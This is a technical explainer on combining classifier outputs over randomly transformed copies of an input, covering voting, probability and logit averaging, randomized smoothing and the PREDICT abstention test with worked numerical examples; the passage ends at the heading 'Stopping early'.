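# Majority voting over randomly transformed copies of an input: how the winning class is chosen and when it can be trusted

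## What voting over random copies computes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It normally runs once on each input, but it can also run on many randomly altered copies of the same input, with a rule to combine the outputs into a single answer. The most common rule is a vote, in which each copy adds one vote for the class the classifier ranks first on that copy, and the class with the most votes is the answer.

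Engineers use voting to raise accuracy, to resist inputs that an adversary has tampered with, and to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. Much of its appeal is that it works with any classifier that can be run repeatedly. The result is harder to interpret, because the winning class can differ from the one the classifier returns most often over all possible transformations, and either class can be wrong.

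### From one input to a hundred votes

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten classes, zero to nine. Given an image, it computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers, and a function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, write it for $C$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ as

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_j)}.$$

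With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so on a single run the class with the highest logit also has the highest softmax output. The outputs sum to 1 like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that a class with a score of 0.67 is correct 67% of the time.

The other ingredient is a transformation distribution, which is a set of possible alterations and the chance of each. Each draw from it produces one copy of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, with its strength set by a single parameter, $\sigma$. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) cuts random 90 by 90 pixel squares from a 224 by 224 image and enlarges each to full size.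 *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on a side, places it at a random position on a 331 by 331 canvas, and fills the border with zeros.

That last scheme has 12,528 possible outcomes, and it shows why the definition includes the probability of each one. An image at 330 pixels fits the canvas in only 4 positions, while one at 299 pixels fits in 1,089. If all 32 sizes are equally likely, each placement of the largest image is about 270 times as likely as each placement of the smallest. Assigning different probabilities to the same 12,528 outcomes would give a different transformation distribution, which could produce a different winner.

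The classifier then runs on each copy, and the class it ranks first is that copy's vote. A copy counts as one vote for six whether the classifier gives six a score of 0.51 or 0.99.

Not every system that draws random copies takes a vote. Xie and colleagues use one random copy per prediction, and Guo and colleagues average the classifier's predictions over 30 crops. *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) takes a vote over 100 copies of each handwritten digit. As an example with invented counts, suppose a classifier in a similar set-up sees 100 copies of a handwritten six and labels 47 of them as six, 38 as five and 15 as zero.

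Six has a plurality, meaning more votes than any other class. It does not have a majority, meaning more than half of all votes, since 53 copies went elsewhere. With only two classes, the terms are equivalent except in ties. With ten classes, 11 votes out of 100 can be enough for a plurality. Many papers use "majority vote" for both. Kou and colleagues, for example, use it for a rule that picks the class with the largest share, however small. The difference matters when a guarantee depends on a majority. For example, the procedure Cohen and colleagues use to certify a prediction requires a probability above one half.

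### Three reasons to do it

The oldest and simplest reason to use transformed copies is to improve accuracy. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) describes test-time augmentation as pooling predictions from several transformed versions of an input, so that the answer doesn't depend on a single unfavourable crop. The transformations need not be random. The paper's standard method combines 2 flips, 5 crops and 3 scales into a fixed set of 30 versions.

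Defence is another purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that the change may be too small for a person to see, so that people still recognise the original class. Xie and colleagues show a photograph of a king penguin that a network classifies correctly and a doctored version, to the eye the same picture, that the network classifies as a chihuahua. In the formal definition that Guo and colleagues use, $x'$ is an adversarial example of $x$ for a classifier $h$ if

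$$h(x') \neq h(x) \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \leq \rho,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two inputs are and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. This compares the new answer with the old one. Kou and colleagues compare it with the true label instead, which comes to the same thing whenever the classifier was right about $x$. The hope behind random copies is that an attacker has fitted the alteration to particular pixels in particular places, and that moving, resizing or blurring those pixels spoils the fit. Since the attacker does not know which copies the system will draw, there is no single version to aim at.

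Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every copy of the input and chooses the class that the classifier most often assigns to the noisy copies. If that class leads by enough, it can be proved that no change to the original input below a calculable size will alter the answer. The proof does not show that the answer is correct. If a classifier mistakes a six for a five on nearly every noisy copy, its answer will be very stable but wrong.

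### Four classes that can differ

Write $T(x)$ for a random copy of the input $x$, $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the copies actually drawn, $f(t)$ for the vote on copy $t$, and $p_k(t)$ for the softmax probability of class $k$ on that copy. The sample winner is the class with the most votes among the copies drawn:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(t_i) = k].$$

In the example it is six. That result comes from one run of the procedure, and 100 fresh copies of the same image could produce a different one.

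The modal class is the class that a fresh random copy is most likely to vote for:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_k \Pr[f(T(x)) = k].$$

The classifier, the input and the transformation distribution together determine the modal class, except in exact ties, and the sample winner settles on it as copies are added. With random resizing and padding, one could find the modal class exactly by running all 12,528 outcomes and weighting each by its probability. The outcomes of Gaussian noise cannot be listed this way. Cohen and colleagues state that the main drawback of their method is that nobody can compute these vote probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates the modal class from votes.

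Averaging the probabilities before choosing gives the top mean-probability class:

$$\bar{c} = \arg\max_k \mathbb{E}[p_k(T(x))].$$

The class with the highest mean score, like the modal class, is defined over the whole transformation distribution, and a system estimates it by averaging scores over the copies it has drawn. The two classes can differ because a class may narrowly score highest on many copies but score very low on the rest.

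The correct class is the true label of the original input, and it appears in none of the three formulas. The digit is a six because the writer wrote a six, and computation on the copies cannot supply that fact.

The phrase "the most probable class" is used in two senses. Cohen and colleagues use it for the modal class. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first defence of this type, which selects the class with the highest expected score, the top mean-probability class. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call the classifier that returns the modal class "hard" and the one that returns the top mean-probability class "soft". They build their attacks against the soft classifier, because averages change smoothly with the input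 and votes jump, and then certify the hard one. A proof about the modal class does not establish the same guarantee for the top mean-probability class.

### Where the gaps come from

Voting fails when someone wrongly assumes that two of these four classes are the same. The repairs differ greatly depending on which two they are.

The class that wins the sample vote can differ from the modal class by chance, just as a poll of 100 voters can put the losing candidate ahead. Drawing more copies makes this less likely. When more copies would take too much computation, the system can abstain, returning no class if the counts are too close to settle which class leads.

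Sampling more copies does not resolve a disagreement between the modal class and the class with the highest mean probability. Each estimate becomes more precise, but the two classes still differ because they come from different combining rules. The remedy is to decide which rule the task calls for and to name that rule when reporting the result.

The serious gap is between the modal class and the correct class, and it often arises because the transformation has moved the input towards another class. Shanmugam and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "palace" for which the pooled prediction was "dome". A close crop of a palace can be a good picture of a dome. Kou and colleagues altered digits by repeatedly replacing a random pixel with one of its neighbours. After 300 replacements, the vote classified some untampered sixes as fours or fives, although the classifier had read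 them all correctly beforehand.

Adding copies can make a wrong answer more likely. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) shows that, with two possible answers, additional votes on any one input favour whichever answer a single run is more likely to give, right or wrong. With more than two classes, the sample winner still settles on the modal class as copies are added. If the modal class for a picture of a six is five, the system will return five more and more reliably.

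In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) reports a case where the other two causes can be ruled out. The study tested four models on each of three collections of medical images, averaging predictions over 50 copies with random flips, small rotations, crops and changes of colour and blur. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 pairings, and one small network's accuracy on bowel-tissue images fell from 88% to 60%. Using 100 copies did not recover the lost accuracy, so the sample was not too small. Majority voting did about as badly as averaging, so the combining rule was not to blame either. The remaining cause is the transformation, which produced images unlike the unaltered ones on which the models had trained. The images were only 28 pixels on a side, where a slight rotation changes a large share of the pixels. The loss would probably differ in size on sharper pictures, but the same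 checks could be used to find its cause.

The fix in such a case is to use a gentler transformation or to train the classifier on transformed inputs. Cohen and colleagues train on noisy images for this reason. Sometimes, though, the transformation isn't the cause, and the classifier was wrong about the original too. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of voting in models that answer questions about images, notes that voting will not remove a mistake that a model repeats on every attempt.

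### What 47 votes settle

In a count of the votes from 100 copies of the handwritten six, the sample winner is six, with a plurality of 47 votes and a lead of 9 over five.

The counts make six the best guess for the modal class, but its lead could be due to chance. If five and six were equally likely, one of them would still lead by nine votes or more in nearly four runs out of ten. The margin is the modal class's vote probability minus the runner-up's. If six is the modal class, the estimated margin is nine percentage points, but the true margin could be much larger or close to zero.

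We can infer even less from the counts about which class has the highest mean probability, because the system discarded the probabilities when it reduced each copy to one vote. Five may have been a close second on most of the 47 copies classified as six, and far ahead on the 38 classified as five. In that case, five would have the higher mean probability. Checking this requires the softmax outputs for all 100 copies.

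The correct class in this example is six, so the tally gives an estimate of 47% for the per-copy accuracy, the chance that a random copy of this image votes for the correct class. With ten classes, this accuracy can be below one half and a large enough vote will still choose six, as long as each copy is more likely to vote for six than for five, the runner-up. In a deployed system, though, the correct class is unknown. The same 47, 38 and 15 votes could come from a five whose copies often look like sixes, or from a six that an attacker has altered to pass for a zero. Kou and colleagues show sixes altered in this way for which the vote over random copies recovers the right answer. We can't tell from the tally alone whether the 15 votes for zero are left over from an attack or are a mistake this classifier makes on a badly smudged six.

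## Choosing how to combine the outputs

A system that records only the top-ranked class for each copy is left with just a vote count, such as 47, 38 and 15. Keeping the classifier's full output for each copy allows other ways to combine the outputs, and the choice of rule can change the answer.

### Four rules and what they discard

Three common rules give each class a score and return the class with the highest one. With $z_k(t)$ for the logit of class $k$ on copy $t$, and the other symbols as before, the scores are

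$$V_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(t_i) = k], \qquad P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_k(t_i), \qquad L_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_k(t_i).$$

$V_k$ is the share of votes for class $k$, $P_k$ is its mean probability and $L_k$ is its mean logit. Li and colleagues use the standard names for the three rules: hard voting, soft voting and logit averaging. (Soft voting involves no votes.)

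Counting votes ignores how confident the classifier is in each prediction. It also uses only the top class for each copy, so a class that comes a close second on every copy gets no votes.

Taking the mean probability gives confident copies more weight. When two classes are compared, each copy contributes the difference between their probabilities, so one copy that leans towards B by 0.9 cancels nine copies that lean towards A by 0.1. This is sensible if confident copies are right more often than hesitant ones, which isn't always the case. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, studied random crops with CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names. They note that a crop covering 8% of an image and showing only background can still produce a confident prediction. Over all their test images, a randomly chosen correct crop had a 79% chance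 of being more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. On images where the combined answer was wrong although at least one crop had the right class, that chance was 50%, which means confidence didn't help distinguish correct crops from wrong ones.

The mean logit is less obvious. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_k(t) = z_k(t) - \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_j(t)).$$

The last term is the same for every class on a given copy, so it cannot affect the ranking. Ranking classes by mean logit is therefore the same as ranking them by the geometric mean of their probabilities, $\left(\prod_i p_k(t_i)\right)^{1/n}$. Because this is based on a product, a single probability near zero can greatly lower a class's score. Multiplying probabilities makes sense when each copy provides independent evidence. Copies of one image share the image and the classifier, so their errors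 tend to be correlated, and one probability near zero can count for far more than it should.

The strict rule returns class $k$ only if every copy votes for it ($V_k = 1$), and otherwise returns no class. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* calls this rule "match all" and rejects it as overly strict, because even untampered inputs often fail it. If the per-copy accuracy is 99%, 100 independent copies all vote for the correct class only 37% of the time, and 500 copies do so less than 1% of the time. Adding copies makes this rule return fewer answers, but makes the answers of the other three rules more stable.

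### Five copies, three winners

Suppose we run a classifier with classes A, B and C on five copies of an input. It gives A 0.50, B 0.01 and C 0.49 on three of the copies, and A 0.01, B 0.90 and C 0.09 on the other two.

A comes first on three copies and B on two, so A wins the vote. The mean probabilities are $(3 \times 0.50 + 2 \times 0.01)/5 = 0.304$ for A, $(3 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.90)/5 = 0.366$ for B, and $(3 \times 0.49 + 2 \times 0.09)/5 = 0.330$ for C. B has the highest mean because its probability is 0.90 on the two copies where it comes first, while A's is only 0.50 on its three.

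For the mean logits, it is enough to multiply the probabilities:

$$\text{A: } 0.50^3 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0000125, \quad \text{B: } 0.01^3 \times 0.90^2 \approx 0.0000008, \quad \text{C: } 0.49^3 \times 0.09^2 \approx 0.00095.$$

C beats A by a factor of 76. C did not rank first on any copy, but it is the only class that never had a probability near zero. The scores in the third row are the fifth roots, rescaled to add up to one.

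| Rule | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | A |
| Mean probability | 0.304 | 0.366 | 0.330 | B |
| Mean logit, as rescaled geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | C |
| All copies must agree | – | – | – | none |

These numbers show where each rule is fragile, though not which class is correct. If 0.01 of probability moved from A to C on each of the first three copies, all three votes would switch to C and C would win the vote, while the mean probabilities would barely change. If instead one of the last two copies gave C 0.0001 rather than 0.09, with the difference going to B, the vote would still pick A and the mean probability would still pick B, but the winner by mean logit would switch from C to A.

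Majority voting and averaging the logits are both related to extreme cases of averaging the probabilities. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, and a high one evens them out. Farina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that averaging the probabilities at a temperature of zero amounts to majority voting, since each copy then gives its first-ranked class a probability of one. At very high temperatures, differences between softmax outputs become proportional to differences between logits, so the mean probability ranks the classes in the same order as the mean logit.

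With the five copies, the class with the highest mean probability depends on the temperature. A wins only below about 0.03, where even a split of 0.50 to 0.49 becomes a clear preference. B wins at the usual temperature of 1. C wins at 2, where the mean probabilities are 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37. Engineers often tune the temperature to calibrate a classifier, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With one classifier and one temperature, this tuning changes neither the votes nor the order of the mean logits. It can change which class has the highest mean probability, so a system that chooses the winner this way should treat the temperature as part of its rule.

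### Which rule is more accurate

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) compared all three scoring rules on the same kind of random copies in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Their defence applies a random sequence of up to 14 alterations, such as blur, noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, to each copy and combines 20 copies by default. They tested it on photographs from ten classes, unaltered and with adversarial changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. Mean probability was a good compromise between voting, which had poor accuracy on the unaltered photographs, and mean logits, which had poor accuracy under attack, and they adopted it for all their models. The comparison under attack deserves less weight than the one on unaltered photographs, since their strongest attack cut this defence's accuracy from 89% to 6%.

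Mean logits are probably weak under attack because logits are unbounded. An attacker who drives the correct class's logit very low on a few copies can outweigh all the rest, whereas one copy can lower a mean probability by at most $1/n$. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that a majority vote over several networks resisted attacks better than the sum of their logits, which ranks classes exactly as the mean does. This evidence is only indirect, because the study combined the outputs of different networks on one image.

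Without an attacker, the choice of method usually makes little difference. Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, combined model outputs over the eight rotations and reflections of microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up. These eight versions are a fixed set rather than a random draw. Averaging raised accuracy by 0.30 percentage points for models pretrained on tissue images and by 1.28 points for general-purpose ones. Averaging logits and averaging probabilities worked equally well, and weighting each version by its confidence did slightly worse. Voting lost about 30% of the gain, or a few tenths of a point.

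Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, found a larger gap. They tested a 2.2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and altered both the image and the wording of the question. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the "classes" are the tokens in its vocabulary. At each step, a rule combines the copies' outputs to choose one token, and every copy continues from that token. The table shows scores on nine benchmarks, with 1,000 examples from each.

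| Benchmark | Simple average | Entropy-weighted average | Majority vote | Most confident copy | Original only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 75.6 | 76.6 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| OCRBench | 73.4 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| OCRVQA | 11.8 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| GQA | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| TextVQA | 72.8 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| AI2D | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
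| MME-RealWorld | 31.1 | 31.0 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 27.8 |
| AMBER | 75.4 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| COCO Captions | 15.9 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 9.1 |
| Mean | 47.9 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 |

Simple averaging takes the mean of each token's probability across the copies. The entropy-weighted average gives more weight to copies whose probability is concentrated on few tokens, and the "most confident" rule picks the token with the highest probability on any single copy. Simple averaging beat voting on eight of the nine benchmarks and by 1.3 points overall, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1 points on AI2D. Voting did better on COCO Captions, where the score measures word overlap with a reference caption instead of accuracy.

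Kaya and colleagues explain that averaging preserves confidence information, but the model's confidence is too unreliable to justify giving confident copies extra weight. The mean scores fit this explanation. Of the four rules, relying on confidence alone did worst, ignoring it did better, and using it in moderation did best. However, the model was choosing a long string of tokens, where an early choice affects all the later ones, so the gap may be a different size when choosing one class for one image.

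*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined two to eight models, each working from a single type of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size. Averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating each model's temperature before averaging closed part of the gap. Separate models can differ widely in how overconfident they are, so their probabilities may not be equally reliable. Transformed copies that pass through a single classifier avoid much of this problem because they share one temperature.

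### How often the rules disagree

*StableTTA*, by Li and colleagues, is partly a study of these disagreements. It includes an example with three sets of logits on which the three rules each give a different answer, and it relates how often the rules disagree to how much the logits vary from copy to copy.

On the direction of that relationship, the paper contradicts itself. The section that introduces the problem ends with the statement that reduced variance leads to more inconsistencies. A figure caption in the same section, and a derivation and a simulation in the appendix, all have disagreement rising with variance. The derivation is right. It assumes two classes whose logits follow bell curves with means $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a copy votes for class 1 is then

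$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the gap between the means, nearly every copy votes for class 1, the mean logit favours class 1 too, and the rules agree. As $\sigma$ grows, both leads shrink relative to the random variation in the sample, and chance can tip one rule without tipping the other. When the variation swamps the gap completely, the formula for large samples puts the disagreement between voting and mean logits at about 21%.

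This kind of disagreement is due to random sampling. A bell curve is symmetric, so the class with the higher mean logit is also the modal class, and the two rules converge as the system draws more copies. In the worked example, though, the rules disagree because the five copies are of two distinct kinds. If 60% of all possible copies were of the first kind and 40% of the second, the three rules would still give three different answers however many copies the system drew. The analysis by Li and colleagues doesn't cover that case.

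The table shows how much the choice of rule can affect accuracy on real images. It gives some of their results with 32 copies on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for an old network (AlexNet) and a more modern one (ResNet-50).

| Network and transformation | Original only | Vote | Mean probability | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flips and crops | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
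| AlexNet, rotation, shift, scale and shear | 56.5 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| AlexNet, mixup | 56.5 | 61.9 | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-50, flips and crops | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50, rotation, shift, scale and shear | 80.9 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50, mixup | 80.9 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 90.5 |

When the transformation alters a single image, the rules differ by about a point at most, and mean probability matches or slightly beats the others. The large gaps come from mixup, which blends each image with another from the same batch. Li and colleagues took batches of 16 from a test set sorted by class, so on average 92% of the images in a batch belonged to one class. The two blended images therefore usually had the same correct class, and the rise from 56.5% to 75.5% would not hold if images arrived in random order.

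The same condition applies to StableTTA-I, the method the paper proposes for such batches. It keeps only the highest few logits for each copy, sets the others to that copy's lowest value, and averages across copies. Li and colleagues intend it for burst photographs, video and factory inspection, where neighbouring images often show the same thing. A second method, StableTTA-II, works on one image at a time. It takes fixed crops of the network's internal features instead of the image and averages the resulting logits, so the part of the network that needs the most computation runs only once. This raised the accuracy of an older version of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 77.5%, slightly above the 77.2% that earlier work reported for ten ordinary crops.

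### What speaks for each rule

For accuracy on ordinary inputs, averaging the predicted probabilities is the best starting point when one classifier processes all the copies and its full outputs are available. This method was at or near the top in every single-classifier comparison that altered one input at a time, though it often beat voting by less than one percentage point. Learned weights for the copies or a second classifier trained on the whole output distribution can improve on a plain average, but both need labelled examples.

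Averaging logits works well when the transformations are mild enough to leave the object visible in every copy, because a near-zero probability is then more likely to be real evidence against a class. It works poorly when a bad crop or an attacker can push a logit to an extreme. Requiring every copy to agree is practical when there are only a few copies and a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

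Voting has advantages that accuracy tables don't show. It needs only labels, so it works with a commercial service that returns a class name and no scores. It also limits the influence of any one copy. A copy that switches from A to B reduces A's lead over B by two votes, however extreme its logits. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same point about voting among networks, but cautions that a group of similar networks can still dominate the result. Averaging logits puts no limit on one copy's influence. Averaging probabilities does, but a confident prediction comes much closer to that limit than an uncertain one.

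Vote counts are also easy to test statistically. If A and B were equally likely, the number of votes for A among the copies that chose either would follow a binomial distribution, like heads in coin tosses, so a standard test shows whether A's lead could be due to chance. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds the chance that a vote misses the most frequent answer, using only the number of draws, the number of possible answers and the margin. Other formulas give comparable bounds for averaged probabilities, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but bounds for averaged logits require further assumptions about how the logits vary. A system that needs the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues has to count votes anyway, because the guarantee is about the modal class.

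Farina and colleagues show that voting can also compete on accuracy. Their method takes a vote among the most confident crops. It matched or beat more elaborate ways of adapting CLIP to a single image and ran almost ten times faster than a standard one. The speed does not come from voting instead of averaging, since both take little compute. A system that stores the outputs can test every rule on labelled inputs without rerunning the classifier, and so find which does best. Choosing the copies may deserve more effort than choosing the rule. On a set of difficult photographs, Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that the choice of which crops to keep made a difference of 18.9 percentage points, while the way of combining them made a difference of 2.1.

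## How many copies to draw and when to withhold an answer

We can test statistically whether the sample winner is the modal class using only a model of how the votes arise. If the system draws each copy independently from the same transformation distribution, the votes are independent and each goes to class $k$ with the same probability $p_k$. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts from repeated rolls of a loaded die with one face per class. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses this model for noisy copies. The model does not depend on how the classifier works or which class is correct.

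### How many copies a margin requires

Let A be the modal class and $j$ any other class. Each copy scores $+1$ if it votes for A, $-1$ if it votes for $j$, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is $p_A - p_j$, which is at least the margin $g$. Class $j$ can tie or beat A only if the scores add up to zero or less, so their average has to fall at least $g$ below its expected value.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. If $n$ independent quantities each lie in a range of width $w$, their average falls $t$ or more below its expected value with probability at most $\exp(-2nt^2/w^2)$. The scores run from $-1$ to $+1$, so $w = 2$, and setting $t = g$ gives $\exp(-ng^2/2)$. There are $K-1$ rivals, and the chance that at least one of them catches A is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

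$$\Pr[\text{sample winner} \neq \text{modal class}] \leq (K-1)\exp(-n g^2/2).$$

To keep this below a chosen failure chance $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$n = \frac{2}{g^2}\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}$$

copies. With ten classes and a failure chance of 0.001, that is about 1,800 copies at a margin of 0.1 and about 45,500 at a margin of 0.02. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The number of classes matters much less: with 1,000 classes instead of ten, a margin of 0.1 needs about 2,800 copies.

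The formula gives more copies than are needed. When two classes split the votes 55 to 45, for example, about 950 copies are enough to bring the failure chance down to 0.001. A sharper version replaces $\exp(-g^2/2)$ with $1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_j})^2$, which helps most when the votes are widely scattered. If the modal class gets 19% of the votes and nine rivals get 9% each, the margin is again 0.1, but by the sharper version about 490 copies are enough.

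For a real input, though, the margin is unknown. The formula is useful for planning, but judging a completed vote requires a test that uses only the counts.

### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues provide such a test in a procedure named PREDICT:

1. Draw $n$ copies, with $n$ fixed in advance, and count the votes.
2. Take the two highest counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Compute the two-sided p-value for a fair split, which is the chance that $n_A + n_B$ tosses of a fair coin come out at least as lopsided as $n_A$ to $n_B$, in either direction.
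4. If the p-value is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The guarantee is that PREDICT returns a class other than the modal class with probability at most $\alpha$.

Suppose 100 copies split 58 to 42 between two classes. A fair coin flipped 100 times gives a split at least that lopsided about 13% of the time, so at a significance level of 0.001 the procedure abstains. It also abstains at 66 to 34, where the p-value is 0.0018, and first returns an answer at 67 to 33, where the p-value is 0.0009. A 58% share is stronger evidence in a larger sample. If 1,000 copies split 580 to 420, the p-value is below one in a million.

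PREDICT also abstains on the handwritten six, since a lead of 47 to 38 would arise by chance nearly four times in ten. If the votes stayed in the same proportions, it would take roughly 1,150 copies for the lead to pass the test. But if 47% and 38% were the true vote probabilities, PREDICT would still abstain about half the time with that many copies, because chance would often make the lead smaller. Getting an answer nine times out of ten would take about 2,200 copies.

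PREDICT, unlike certification, can return a class that has no majority. With 1,000 classes, a class with 14 votes out of 100 passes at level 0.001 if the other 86 votes each went to a different class.

### Testing a leader picked from the same votes

PREDICT seems to break a basic rule of statistics, which is to choose a comparison before seeing the data. A test of class five against class six is fair if we chose that pair beforehand. If we wait to see which of ten classes comes out ahead and then test that class, we have picked the lead because it was large. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for every extra comparison that could have been made.

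Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that the two-sided test needs no such correction. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in 2016, in which Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214, and the other options fewer. If Trump and Cruz were tied, their 490 combined votes would behave like fair coin tosses, and the two-sided p-value for a 276 to 214 split is 0.006. This is good evidence that Trump led, even though nobody chose the pair in advance. PREDICT would abstain on the same counts at its usual level of 0.001.

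The proof starts from a case where the wrong class, $j$, has won, and fixes the total number of votes that $j$ and the modal class A received. The hardest case is when $j$ and A are equally likely, so that each of these votes is a fair coin toss. Knowing that $j$ finished ahead rules out the half of the outcomes in which A did, which doubles the probability of each remaining outcome. A lead that had probability $q$ without this knowledge therefore has probability $2q$ with it. The two-sided p-value is already $2q$, so it accounts for knowing which class won.

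With many classes, it is enough to test the winner against the runner-up. Hung and Fithian show that this comparison has the largest p-value of all those between the winner and another class, so a winner that passes it would pass the rest. Only one class can win a given vote, so if each wrong class passes the test in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the votes it wins, the chance of returning a wrong class is at most $\alpha$, however many classes there are.

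The threshold depends only on the votes for the top two classes, which makes the test more sensitive when votes are scattered. Hung and Fithian compare the test with an older method whose threshold depends on the total number of votes. With 50 votes, when each vote has a 30% chance of going to one class and the other nine classes share the rest equally, their test identifies the leader about 30% of the time at the 5% level, compared with about 10% for the older method.

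Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, found two errors in this work, the first of which concerns ties. Hung and Fithian's guarantee is supposed to hold among the votes that a wrong class wins, but it can fail there when ties for first place are possible. The published proof for PREDICT relies on that guarantee. Sood's counterexample has three groups with at most four successes each. Ties become rarer as copies are added, so the effect on a vote over hundreds of copies is probably small. With two classes, ties are not a problem, because PREDICT returns the wrong class with probability at most $\alpha/2$ however it breaks them. Sood also gives a version of the test that handles ties correctly.

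The second error is the claim that one can relax the level by a factor of $K/(K-1)$. This claim fails if the aim is to show that the winner is strictly ahead. With ten classes, the change would only have moved the level from 0.001 to 0.0011, so ignoring it makes little difference.

A system that returns several classes can also compare the second class with the third, and so on down the list. Jia and colleagues extend PREDICT in this way, and their version abstains if any comparison fails. This is stricter than necessary when the order doesn't matter, because a near-tie between first and second makes it abstain even if both are far ahead of the third.

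### Fixed crops, shared noise and ties

The test assumes that copies are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set of crops or rotations. A tissue image, for example, has only eight rotations and reflections. If all eight vote for the same class, there is no doubt about the winner, yet the p-value is 0.008 and PREDICT abstains at level 0.001. Running a fixed set repeatedly causes the opposite problem. Eight versions that split 5 to 3 will split 500 to 300 after a hundred passes, which makes the p-value tiny even though the repeats add no information. When the transformation distribution has few possible outcomes, running them all avoids sampling error altogether, as Voráček notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

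Copies can also depend on one another. Suppose a system draws ten noise patterns and applies each to ten slightly shifted crops, and the votes split 70 to 30. Taken as 100 independent votes, this has a p-value of 0.00008. If copies with the same noise always vote alike, there are only ten independent votes, split 7 to 3, and the p-value is 0.34. Reusing a random seed, or adding one noise pattern to a whole batch, also makes copies dependent. Sharing the original image doesn't invalidate the test, because the test only concerns how copies of that image vote. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) extends the winner's test to correlated measurements that follow bell curves, but vote counts are a different kind of data, and drawing fresh randomness for every copy is simpler.

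A tie for first place gives a p-value of 1, so PREDICT abstains. Ties can bias a system that always answers, because many programming libraries resolve them in favour of the class with the lowest number. With 100 copies and two equally likely classes, about 8% of votes end in a tie, and such a system would assign all of these to the same class. Choosing at random among the tied classes removes the bias.

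### Stopping early

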